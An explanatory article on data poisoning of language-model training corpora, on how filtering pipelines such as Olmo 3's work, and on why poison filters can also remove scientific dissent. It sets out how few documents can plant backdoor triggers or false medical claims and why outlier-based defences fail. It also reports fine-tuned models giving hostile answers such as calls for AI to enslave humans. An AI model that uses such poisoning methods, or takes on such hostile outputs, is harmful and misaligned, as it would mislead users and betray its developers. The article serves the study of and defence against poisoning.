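# Separating Poisoned Data from Scientific Dissent in AI Training Corpora

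## Poisoned text, honest error and scientific dissent in a training corpus

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from a training corpus, a body of text that can run to trillions of words, most of it from the public web. Before training, developers apply data filters, which are rules or classifiers (programs that sort documents into classes) that remove documents or reduce their weight in training. One purpose of filtering is to prevent data poisoning, in which someone places documents in a corpus to change what a model trained on it does or says. Filters aimed at planted falsehoods can also catch scientific dissent, a sincere and reasoned claim that contradicts what most experts in the field hold. Dissenters are often wrong, but some of their claims have become accepted knowledge, and a model cannot learn a claim from papers that its developers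 removed.

Suppose somebody uses a language model to write two thousand articles, with invented patients and clinics, reporting that a common blood-pressure drug causes hearing loss. Suppose the same web crawl also picks up four papers by a small group of doctors who argue that an infection causes a disease that nearly all specialists attribute to stress and diet. Fake articles like those about the drug can be produced quickly. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) tested what planted medical falsehoods do to a model. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they generated 150,000 articles within 24 hours and needed only about 2,000 for their test on vaccines.

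The two sets look much alike on the page. Both use the language of medical journals, contradict the standard account of their subject, and cite a thin literature, because few other people have written about the claim. They differ in whether the patients existed, who paid for the work, and whether two thousand articles had two thousand authors or one. A filter that works on text alone has none of this information. It will admit both sets if it passes fluent medical prose, and may remove both if it rejects whatever disagrees with most of the corpus.

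Even the majority of the text on a topic can be misleading. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* shows that the names of specific medicines are among the rarest medical terms in The Pile, a public corpus that many researchers have trained on. Two thousand poisoned articles could therefore make up a large share of all the text on one drug, and the honest pages might then look like the outliers. According to *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of risks to health systems, the size of the datasets also makes expert screening impractical and prohibitively expensive.

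### From web crawl to fine-tuning

Most developers say little about how they filter. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes its data and code. *Olmo 3* (2025), its report on a family of open models, gives a count of web documents for nearly every step. The institute started from Common Crawl, a public web archive, with a cutoff at the end of 2024.

| Step | What it removes | Web documents left |
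|---|---|---|
| Crawl and text extraction | Menus, layout and code around the text | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based filters | Spam and adult sites, very short or long pages, repetitive or symbol-heavy text, languages other than English | 38.8 billion |
| Exact deduplication | Identical copies | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicate removal | Copies that differ only in details such as headers | 9.8 billion |
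| Repeated-passage removal | Boilerplate inside documents, 14% of the text | 9.7 billion |
| Selection by topic and quality score | Mostly low-scoring documents | 3.15 billion |

Nearly 99% of the crawled documents have gone by the last row, and no step checks whether a document is true.

Some documents are excluded before the first row. Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away. The institute's separate crawler for academic papers obeyed such requests and did not bypass paywalls, so it would miss a dissenting paper in a subscription journal unless a free copy existed elsewhere. It collected 238 million PDF files, of which 108 million remained after filtering for language, spam, duplication, private information and layout.

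The rules in the second row concern form. The drug articles and the doctors' papers would both pass them, though a dissenting paper in Polish or Japanese would not. Deduplication does more against a careless poisoner: one article pasted onto two thousand sites shrinks to a single document. Two thousand separately worded articles mostly stay. (The order of the steps varies between developers; the institute ran its rules before it looked for copies.)

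The quality score comes from a small classifier. The institute trained it using chatbot conversations and plain-language forum explanations as good examples and ordinary web text as bad ones, so a high score means that a document resembles a clear, helpful answer. The institute divided its documents into 24 topics, split each topic into 20 tiers by score, and drew more heavily on the upper tiers. In one example it gives, the bottom 40% is left out and the top 5% appears seven times. An article written by a language model probably has an advantage, because language models also wrote much of the text in the good examples.

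*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much planted text survives a pipeline of this kind. The researchers ran simulated web pages with planted comments through the institute's filters. The general rules kept 28.8% of the pages, the language rules kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of the remainder, so 5.5% survived overall. The figure for pages with their natural comments was 7.2%, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. The filters removed most pages of both kinds for reasons unrelated to the planting. Because the planted comments averaged under 40 words and the filters score whole documents, the result applies less directly to complete articles like the drug batch. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found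 that rewriting destroyed unnatural planted strings but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims.

According to *FLUX* (2026), pipelines built on Common Crawl have largely similar designs, and rules alone cannot remove text that is well formed but poor in content, which requires a classifier. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a comparison of filtering strategies, reports that quality-based filters do not necessarily remove harmful content. Some developers therefore add a content filter. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), for example, describes a separate classifier that detects material the developer's policy prohibits.

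Developers use the remaining text for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. They then fine-tune the model on a smaller, chosen set of data that shapes how it answers, and they filter that data too. For Olmo 3, the institute dropped examples with unclear licences, unfinished reasoning or excessive repetition. It also dropped examples whose reasoning reflected "Chinese political values", a test of viewpoint, whereas nearly all the earlier tests concerned form.

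### Whether a claim is true and whether someone offered it honestly

Poisoned text can plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when a trigger phrase is present. Claim-level poisoning uses no trigger and aims to make a model assert a particular falsehood. A filter is unlikely to mistake a dissenting paper for a backdoor document, which contains a strange trigger string. It can mistake the paper for claim-level poisoning, because both use ordinary sentences to support an unusual claim.

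To sort such documents one has to ask about truth and about honesty separately.

| | Offered honestly | Offered to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Claim true | Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's papers of the early 1980s linking a bacterium to stomach ulcers | Cigarette makers' publicity for sound research on other causes of lung disease |
| Claim false | Johannes Fibiger's report of 1913 that a parasitic worm causes stomach cancer in rats | The two thousand articles on the invented drug harm |

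Johannes Fibiger won a Nobel Prize for discovering a worm that he believed caused stomach cancer in rats. Later researchers attributed the growths largely to a lack of vitamin A in the rats' diet. A developer might have good reason to give his papers little weight today, but a filter that removed them as poison would misclassify honest work. Honest error is a normal part of research, and a corpus that excluded it would contain only the results that lasted.

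Manufactured doubt is dissent that someone produces or amplifies to serve an interest, whether or not the researchers believe what they write. From the 1950s, American tobacco companies paid for and publicised research on heredity, viruses and air pollution to suggest that the case against smoking was still unsettled. Much of the research was sound, and many of the scientists meant what they wrote. A fact-checker could approve every paper individually and still miss the deception, because it lay in how the companies selected the research. Detecting that selection requires examining many documents together and the record of who promoted them.

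Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, came close to testing this on a language model. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, police in New South Wales reported legal action against 183 people and charges against 24 for allegedly lighting fires on purpose. Facebook posts misreported this as 183 arsonists arrested. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on several versions of the posts, and the misleading wording about arrests still led models to report arson arrests when the text gave the correct number, 24. This is not a pure example, because the wording was itself misleading, but it shows that checking the figures would have missed the problem.

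Honesty is also a property of the person making a claim, so it can't be judged from the text alone. Someone who reads one of the invented drug articles, believes it and copies it onto a patients' forum has made an honest error, even though the post is identical to the poisoner's article. No filter can tell the two documents apart by their text, so separating them requires knowing their provenance, meaning who produced each one, when, from what source, and how it spread.

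### What counts as consensus

Calling a paper dissent assumes that there is a consensus it disagrees with. A scientific consensus is a position that nearly all researchers with the relevant expertise hold because of the evidence and treat as settled enough to build on. A bare majority is not a consensus. If 60% of specialists favour one explanation of a disease and 40% favour another, the question is still open.

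An official position differs from scientific consensus because a ministry or professional society adopts it, and law, caution or politics may influence the decision alongside the evidence. Official positions often follow the consensus, sometimes years late, but they can also have little to do with science. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a paper on the use of AI training methods for censorship, describes a "mainstream values corpus" that the People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, developed to reflect what party leaders consider safe for training. A filter that used such a corpus as its standard would remove disagreement with a government.

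The frequency of a claim in a corpus is easy to count, but it can misrepresent scientific consensus. Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models* that content questioning medical science tends to do far better on social media than content supporting it, and is often over-represented in training data as a result. They also describe "data voids", subjects on which so little text exists that a small group can become the leading source. Curation distorts the counts further. If a developer removes duplicate documents and then repeats the pages it prefers up to seven times, the number of documents supporting a claim partly reflects the developer's choices. One remedy that Ferentinos and colleagues mention is to down-weight medical pages that rely heavily on low-impact journals. This would reduce the influence of many unreliable pages,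 but it could also down-weight the four papers on the infection if only minor journals had been willing to publish that group's earlier work.

A filter's instructions can also use consensus in more than one way. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) contains two rules for a language model that moderates health claims on a platform. Under the permissive rule, the model should remove only claims that directly contradict established scientific consensus. The restrictive rule is to remove any claim without clear mainstream support, and to remove when in doubt. "Unproven" claims therefore stay up under the permissive rule but are removed under the restrictive one. This difference matters a great deal for early or untested ideas, but the permissive rule protects dissent less than it seems to, because dissenters directly contradict the consensus. On a literal reading, Marshall and Warren's papers would have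 been at risk under both rules.

### Admitted poison and wrongful removal

A filter against poisoning can fail by letting planted text through (admitted poison) or by removing a legitimate document (wrongful removal). Given the same information, a stricter filter admits less poison but wrongly removes more legitimate documents.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to train models that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons, and "erred on the side of over-filtering". Their strong filter used a list of blocked terms and removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. For a later phase of training, they compared this filter with a version that also ran the flagged documents through a classifier. The share removed fell from 9.36% to 4.96%, so the classifier would have restored nearly half of what the list removed. They were filtering by topic and did not have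 to decide whether a document was true, but in a filter against false claims, this second check would require settling a scientific question.

A filter that wrongly removed only one per cent of the 9.7 billion deduplicated documents in the Olmo 3 pool would delete 97 million documents. An average error rate can also hide the loss that matters most for dissent. If a filter deleted the four papers on the infection and no other legitimate document, its wrongful-removal rate would be almost zero, but the model would learn nothing of the doctors' case.

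Poisoned text that gets into the corpus can be detected through the model's answers. A user asks about the drug, the model repeats the invented harm, and somebody may trace the answer back to its source. The wrongful removal of dissenting text is harder to detect, because the model then gives the standard explanation of the disease, which is correct according to any test based on current opinion. Rephrasing the question does not help much because, as Ball and Hackemann point out, a model cannot generate information that was absent from pretraining unless later training or the prompt supplies it.

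Developers can keep what they remove and have people read a sample. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, using sentences from Common Crawl that mention gender or regional origin. For each of 500 sentences, two annotators said whether they would remove it, then separately described the harm that could come from keeping it and from removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters had flagged. The researchers deliberately over-sampled sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so this figure is not an estimate for the whole web, and it has no direct bearing on scientific claims. Asking separately about the harm of removal would be useful for scientific papers too.

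An audit of the text a filter removes would be harder to trust when that text is scientific dissent. A careful reader can usually tell that a sentence about a Black singer is not abuse, but could not have known in 1984 that Marshall and Warren were right about ulcers. Most specialists thought they were wrong, and their Nobel Prize came in 2005. The best-qualified gastroenterologists of 1984 might well have approved a filter that removed the two men's papers.

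## What false documents do to a language model

A stricter filter keeps out more false documents but risks removing dissenting papers too, so how strict it should be depends partly on how much harm false documents do to a model trained on them. Experiments since 2025 show that small amounts of planted text can change a model. The size of the change depends on whether the text is meant to install a trigger or to support a claim, and on how much honest text covers the same subject.

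### Backdoors

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training corpus, each pairing a trigger phrase with gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it.

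Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make large models impractical to poison. The largest models in this experiment trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, so 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens (words and word fragments). The number of documents also mattered more than the percentage in tests with a trigger that switched a model from English to German, and in tests of poisoned fine-tuning data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German trigger.

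Making a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase is different from changing what it believes. No honest document contains the trigger, so the poisoned documents are the only evidence in the corpus about what should follow it. But a model trained on a false claim about vaccines also learns from everything else in the corpus about vaccines. The 250 figure therefore does not measure how many documents it takes to make a chatbot repeat a lie.

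### Planting a false claim

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* reports an experiment that used no trigger. Alber and colleagues trained a clean model with 1.3 billion parameters and six poisoned versions whose training text was 0.5% or 1% false medical articles. According to the technology site TechSpot, they targeted 20 topics each in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The poisoned models produced more misinformation on the targeted topics and more harmful text on other medical subjects.

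The researchers then looked for the smallest amount that still had an effect. They report, in a passage quoted by Futurism, that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation "led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". TechSpot reports that at the same 0.001% level, more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. The two figures may count different things. By either measure, the model mostly answers as before but sometimes gives dangerous advice, and even a small increase matters when a system answers health questions for millions of people.

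Standard tests missed the damage, as the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks, or fixed sets of test questions. These include questions from American medical licensing exams and questions about research abstracts, and presumably few of them touch on the planted claims. TechSpot reports that neither careful prompting nor further training on instructions removed the effect, but that checking the models' answers against a database of medical relationships caught much of the misinformation.

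Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on a 70-billion-parameter model trained on two trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles. That estimate assumes that the attack's success depends on the percentage of training text that is false. If it depended on the number of false articles instead, as with the gibberish trigger, the 2,000 articles used in the vaccine test might be enough for the larger model too.

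Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes on web text with added comments that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault or Pfizer over Moderna. They then measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with a clean model of the same size.

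| Model size (parameters) | 0.001% planted, after pretraining | 0.001% planted, after fine-tuning | 0.1% planted, after pretraining | 0.1% planted, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +3.1 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

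Larger models trained on proportionally more text, so 0.001% of the corpus was about 26,000 planted tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. The effect at that percentage grew from 3 to 11 points, which suggests that the amount of planted text matters as well as its share, though larger models may also learn more from each comment. At 0.1%, the effect is close to 20 points at every size and seems to have reached a ceiling.

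Fine-tuning on ordinary chat and safety examples then removed most of the effect in the two largest models. This is more encouraging than the medical result, but the experiments measured different things. Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities of prepared sentences, whereas Alber and colleagues had people review what the models wrote. A model may also have little reason to prefer Citroën or Renault in the first place.

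### How far a planted claim reaches

*Layer of Truth* (2025) defines a model's belief as its preference between a true and a false continuation of the same prompt. By that measure, false beliefs are easy to plant. Tian and Rizoiu further trained eight models on false statements about capitals, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 statements for each false fact. Afterwards, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct comparisons.

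The same models seldom acted on the false fact in a guessing game. A fixed rule picked a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's answers to seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" The rule chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements. Conversely, some models that had seen 500 false statements still preferred the true capital when asked directly, yet their answers led the rule to the false one more often than a clean model's did.

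Other training text changes a model more thoroughly. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained 25 copies of an eight-billion-parameter model, each on 10,000 documents that treated a single false fact as true. The documents included news articles, textbook passages and commentary. These models served as a baseline for a cheaper method, putting the false fact in the prompt. Each trained model used its false fact in estimates that depended on it only through several steps of reasoning. When challenged, it also kept asserting the fact more often than models that had received it in a prompt.

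Sutradhar and Roger also used a tool that turns a model's intermediate calculations into words, and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These words appeared when a model processed false facts in general, but not when it processed the false fact it had trained on. So the model did not seem to be repeating a claim it internally marked as untrue.

The result probably differs from that of the capitals experiment because of how the texts were written. A bare sentence about Berlin supplies only an answer, while thousands of varied documents also supply reasons, consequences and apparent witnesses. Someone who writes two thousand separate articles about an invented drug harm is producing the more persuasive kind of text. Neither experiment tested for the smallest number of documents that changes a belief, so although 1,000 statements and 10,000 documents worked, smaller amounts might too.

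Training on one false fact also made the models worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts or a made-up river. Their scores on three general benchmarks did not noticeably change.

Real misinformation can influence a model in much smaller amounts. In their bushfire experiment, Tian and Rizoiu used 100 passages from misleading Facebook posts, which made up 1.76% of a short round of further training. When they then asked the models for summaries and briefings about the fires, 15 of 36 answers stated that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 1 of 36 for models trained on neutral text and 3 of 36 for models trained on corrected posts. Most prompts did not mention arson. Only seven of the 15 false answers repeated the posts' figure of 183 arrests.

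Repairing a poisoned model can also fail. Tian and Rizoiu retrained one poisoned model on the correct capitals until it preferred the right answer in at least 96% of direct comparisons. In the guessing game it then scored 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from random picks. A clean model that went through the same retraining scored 88.4%. The poisoned model had seen false statements in place of the true ones. A model whose training text contained both scored 82.7% after correction. A web corpus usually contains both, so the 82.7% result is the better guide for pretraining, except on subjects where honest text is scarce.

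### A corpus that contradicts itself

If half the documents on a question give one answer and half give another, a model in pretraining predicts the text best by assigning each answer a probability of one half. The training objective has no term for truth, so it is not obvious that the model should give a true answer a higher probability than its frequency in the documents.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether it does. The main corpus contained 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. After training, Krestnikov calculated what share of the probability the model gave to the correct solution:

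share = P(correct) ÷ [P(correct) + sum of P(false) over every possible wrong solution]

The sum covers every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have produced. A model that merely copied the proportions in its corpus would score exactly 50%.

When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solutions a 59.0% share. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the share was 48.8%, effectively no preference. The false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter text gets a little more probability. Models with up to 3.08 billion parameters, trained on a larger corpus of the same kind, gave similar results. At the largest size, the share was 56.6% against random errors and 49.3% against a consistent rule. This is probably because a model can learn a rule whether or not it is correct, but cannot predict a random mistake.

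The usual test exaggerates the advantage of truth over random errors because it compares the correct solution with a single wrong one. On that test, the 86-million-parameter model appears to favour the truth 87% of the time, but random errors divide their probability among many different wrong solutions, so each one has little probability of its own. After correcting for this, Krestnikov withdrew several claims from an earlier version of the work, including the claim that a model's preference for truth grows with the complexity of the false rule. One exception to the main finding was a consistent rule that changed only the first multiplication in each problem. It left the correct solution with 55.6%, and Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this.

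If ordinary text behaves in the same way, careless errors partly cancel out because different writers make different mistakes. The same invented side effect reported in two thousand articles would not cancel out. Nor would a mistaken theory that its supporters apply consistently, or a correct theory that contradicts the majority. Pretraining would then treat a coherent poisoning campaign and a coherent dissenting school alike, apart from how much text each contributes.

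This result may not carry over to commercial models, which are far larger. Krestnikov's problems were also self-contained, whereas a false claim about a drug conflicts with what a corpus contains about its chemistry, its trials and related drugs. A large model might use such connections to discount the claim. One test on ordinary prose is evidence against this. Krestnikov consistently replaced "France" with "Japan" and "Paris" with "Tokyo" in half the Wikipedia paragraphs in a corpus, and models with up to 86 million parameters again showed no preference for the true version.

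### Thinly covered subjects

The frequency of false answers has a strong effect when they are consistent. Krestnikov found that when false solutions made up 60% of the corpus, the model preferred the false one in 72% of comparisons. When they made up 80%, it preferred the false one in 90%.

Suppose a corpus has 500 honest pages about the safety of a rarely prescribed drug. If an attacker added two thousand false articles, 80% of the coverage would be false. If the corpus has 200,000 honest pages on vaccines, the same two thousand articles would make up only about 1% of the text on that subject. An attacker therefore has an advantage in choosing an obscure target, although the vaccine experiment shows that heavy coverage does not give complete protection. Graf and colleagues point out that languages with little text online are exposed in the same way, because a poisoner can more easily supply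 a large part of what exists.

Models are weak on such subjects even without an attack. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys failures on knowledge that appears rarely in training text, and concludes that larger models perform better on average but still fail on rare facts and on knowledge specific to one field, culture or period.

Scientific dissent falls into this category almost by definition, because few specialists write papers developing a claim that nearly all of them reject. In the opening example, the four papers that attribute a disease to infection might share a corpus with many thousands of pages on stress and diet. Even without a filter, a model would learn the doctors' argument poorly.

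A minority position is also easy to counterfeit. If someone added forty fabricated papers in support of the infection theory, more than 90% of the text arguing for it would be fake. A model asked to explain the theory would mostly give the forger's version, with invented patients and exaggerated cure rates. The fabricated papers would distort the four doctors' argument and make it look like part of a fraud.

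Well-covered facts have a different weakness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, fine-tuned models on statements from a network of linked Wikipedia facts and checked which correct answers became wrong. Answers about highly connected entities became wrong more often when the researchers updated neighbouring facts, and updates to facts about those entities spread errors more widely. A poisoner may therefore find it harder to establish a false claim about a major subject, but once established, the claim could corrupt more of the model's other answers.

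### Repetition and the standing of the source

A model might resist false text better if it gave more weight to reliable sources. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested this on conflicts inside the prompt, not in training data, so their results apply most directly to chatbots that search the web and add the pages they find to the prompt. They gave 13 models pairs of tables that disagreed about a fictional person, building or event, and attributed each table to an invented source. Because the facts were fictional and equally plausible, the models could not rely on what they had learned in training.

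The models tended to favour government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. This ranking offers some protection against anonymous falsehoods, but it would also count against a small group of dissenters who publish without institutional backing. Schuster and colleagues point out that industry can capture or lobby an institution, and that a marginalised individual is sometimes more credible than the official view.

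When the prompt included the social media table twice, all 13 models switched from the government version to the social media version, even though both copies came from the same account. Adding a matching table from a second account had about the same effect. When the researchers named both accounts above a single table, the models still favored the government version, so they were evidently responding to repeated text rather than to the number of accounts. Telling the models to assess the sources and disregard repetition helped, but usually did not restore their original preference. Fine-tuning one small model, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%.

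Pretraining may work differently, since the model processes the documents one at a time over months and adjusts its parameters after each batch. Deduplication also removes most exact copies, but a chatbot that searches the web may retrieve several differently worded versions at once.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots through mass publication is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin stories in dozens of languages. The sites publish millions of articles a year but attract few human readers, so researchers suspect they are meant for web crawlers and chatbots. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, published a test of ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of their answers.

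Maxim Alyukov and colleagues disputed this interpretation in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, which the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* published in August 2025. They put 13 questions to four chatbots under varying conditions and found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. Most answers that cited these sites also included a warning that the claims were unverified or disputed. The references tended to appear when a question was about a story that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers concluded that chatbots were filling a data void with the only pages available, and found little evidence of successful manipulation.

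The choice of questions explains much of the gap between 33% and 5%. NewsGuard asked only about false stories that the network had promoted, and some of its prompts presupposed the story or imitated a person trying to spread it. The 33% figure therefore shows how chatbots respond to adversarial questions, while the 5% figure is probably closer to what an ordinary user would have seen.

Neither test can show that the network has changed what a model learned in training. The chatbots could search the web, so a Pravda article might have reached an answer through search instead. Settling the matter would require comparing models trained with and without the network's articles, or at least testing the same model with search switched off. The data-void explanation also does not fully clear the network, because a publisher that floods a subject nobody else covers is exploiting the void, whether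 or not it created the void.

### Retracted papers and paper mills

False text also enters through sources that developers have good reason to trust. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* divides the parts of The Pile into "vulnerable" and "stable". It counts PubMed, the American government's database of biomedical literature, as stable because outsiders cannot upload text to it directly. That is reasonable for anonymous attackers, but the journals PubMed indexes have published thousands of articles from paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated or formulaic papers to researchers who need publications.

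Publishers retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, most of them from journals owned by Hindawi, a Wiley subsidiary. A retraction notice does not reach every copy of a paper, so a model may learn from a copy that a crawler collected before the retraction, or from one on a university website that nobody updated.

Mike Thelwall and colleagues tested ChatGPT 4o-mini, a small model, in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025). They asked it 30 times to assess the quality of each of 217 articles that journals had retracted or other researchers had seriously criticised. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or the relevant errors, and most of the articles received high scores. Thelwall's team also asked the model whether 61 claims from retracted articles were true, and about two-thirds of its answers were positive.

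Some of the 61 claims may be correct, because journals retract papers for plagiarism and faked peer review as well as for false results. The experiment also can't show whether the model learned a claim from the retracted article or from another paper that cited it. It does show that this model did not reliably connect an article with its retraction, even in well-publicised cases.

Most outdated medical text involves no misconduct. According to TechSpot, PubMed includes papers on treatments and tests that better evidence has since replaced. A 1975 paper that recommended bland food and rest for ulcers reported what most doctors then thought. If enough such papers remain in a corpus, they can mislead a model in much the same way as planted text, and can help make it less likely to learn the dissenting view that eventually replaced theirs.

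### Spill-over from fine-tuning on falsehoods

Fine-tuning a model on false or harmful material can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were harmful or hostile to people, including claims that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no such answers.

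In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner and colleagues obtained similar results by fine-tuning models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, meaning they expressed harmful aims or attitudes. Sutradhar and Roger treat the work of Betley and colleagues as part of a wider pattern, in which narrow fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour on subjects far from the training data.

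One control experiment in *Emergent Misalignment* is particularly relevant to honest error. Betley and colleagues used the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a computer security class. Fine-tuning on this version, in which the assistant no longer deceived the person it was supposed to help, did not produce the hostile answers. A model apparently learns something about the assistant's character as well as the content of the examples.

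Training on harmless material can also change how a model answers unrelated questions. For *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give once-standard names for American birds, taken from a nineteenth-century book. The model then often answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. In one case, it named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

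These experiments used small fine-tuning sets in which nearly every example reinforced the same pattern. A few thousand false articles scattered through billions of pretraining documents have a much weaker influence, and the results do not show that they would change a model's general character. The findings matter more for developers who fine-tune a model on disputed science. Fine-tuning only on old papers that contradicted the experts of their day might teach the model the papers' claims, but it could also teach it to answer like a writer of that period or to reject expert opinion where the experts are right.

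## Why filters that look for unusual text also remove minority views

One way to find planted text is to look for documents that don't fit the rest of the corpus. Developers often measure fit by loss, which is high when a model predicts a document badly. They can train a model, discard the documents with the highest loss and train again. This works if honest documents outnumber planted ones, because a model trained mostly on honest text will predict planted text badly. But it will also predict a sincere minority view badly, since most other documents contradict that view. When few documents cover a subject, planted text can become the majority, and the honest documents then have the higher loss.

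### When honest examples become the outliers

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied attacks that target one subpopulation (a group of similar examples) and leave a classifier's performance on everything else nearly unchanged. Planting 126 images in a standard collection of small photographs was enough to make a classifier mislabel 74% of one group.

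The researchers then tested TRIM, a defence that repeatedly trains a model and discards high-loss examples until its selection stops changing. They built an artificial dataset with three groups of 20 examples and added 30 wrongly labelled examples to one group. Because the planted examples outnumbered the genuine ones in that group, the model learned the wrong label for it. The genuine examples then had the higher loss, so TRIM treated them as the attack and discarded them, which made the damage worse.

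Results on real data were mixed. In photographs of faces, the attack cut accuracy on the worst-hit group by 48 percentage points, and TRIM removed all of that damage. In another group, the damage rose from 24 points to 26 after the researchers applied TRIM. The test favoured TRIM, because the researchers gave it the exact number of planted examples, which a developer would not know.

Other defences look for odd clusters in a model's internal calculations. One of them found every planted face in a test but also removed 25.7% of the training set, and the attack still lowered accuracy for the target group by 19 points, compared with 22 before filtering. A second defence removed 15% of a set of film reviews and caught 13.3% of the planted ones, slightly fewer than random deletion would have caught on average.

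Some groups are much easier to attack than others. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, attacked many groups in simple linear classifiers. Attacks needed few planted examples when a classifier could get the target group wrong without doing much worse on the rest of the data. If text corpora work similarly, the easiest target would be an isolated subject, on which a model can be wrong without making mistakes elsewhere. The researchers found it hard to describe the vulnerable groups in everyday terms that held beyond a few selected cases, so a developer may struggle to list in advance the subjects that need protection.

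### The subpopulation theorem

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that, for one type of learner, no defence that uses only the data can work. Their theorem concerns a dataset D of n examples from k non-overlapping groups. Each example is labelled 0 or 1, and the learner knows which group it belongs to. In a corpus, a group might be all the documents on whether a certain drug causes hearing loss, and the label would be each document's answer, yes or no.

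The learner must choose one answer per group. It is "locally dependent" if its answer for a group depends only on that group's labels, so documents about other drugs have no influence. A locally dependent learner that minimises its errors on the training data will choose the majority label in each group.

Write A(D) for the classifier that the learner produces from D. According to the theorem, an attacker can always find a set of planted examples D′, containing at most n/k examples, for which

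P[A(D ∪ D′) = A(D)] < 1/2

In other words, the classifier will more likely than not change. The proof takes four steps.

1. The k groups share n examples, so the smallest group has at most n/k of them.
2. The attacker copies every example in the smallest group and reverses its label.
3. The group now contains equal numbers of 0s and 1s, whatever its original mix, and nothing in the data distinguishes the originals from the copies.
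4. The learner has no majority to follow, so it can only guess.

A learner that breaks the tie at random keeps its original answer half the time. One more planted example gives the false label a majority, so the learner outputs that label instead.

An attack often needs far fewer than n/k planted points, because groups differ in size. Jagielski and colleagues give an example with 1,000 data points and five groups, the smallest of which makes up 1% of the distribution. The general limit, n/k, is 200 planted points, but the smallest group will almost certainly have no more than 20 members, so 20 planted points are enough.

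An example closer to a training corpus has one million documents on 10,000 subjects, so n/k is 100. One subject has 40 documents, all honest and correct. If an attacker adds 40 documents with the opposite answer, the two answers tie, and with 41 the false answer wins by 41 documents to 40. Those 41 documents are about 0.004% of the corpus.

Suppose the 40 documents repeat an old mistake and the 41 newer ones report its correction. The counts are the same as before, so a rule that uses only counts will reject the 41 corrections if it rejects the 41 planted documents. Adding a rule that favours older documents would stop the attack, but it would also block every correction until enough newer documents had accumulated.

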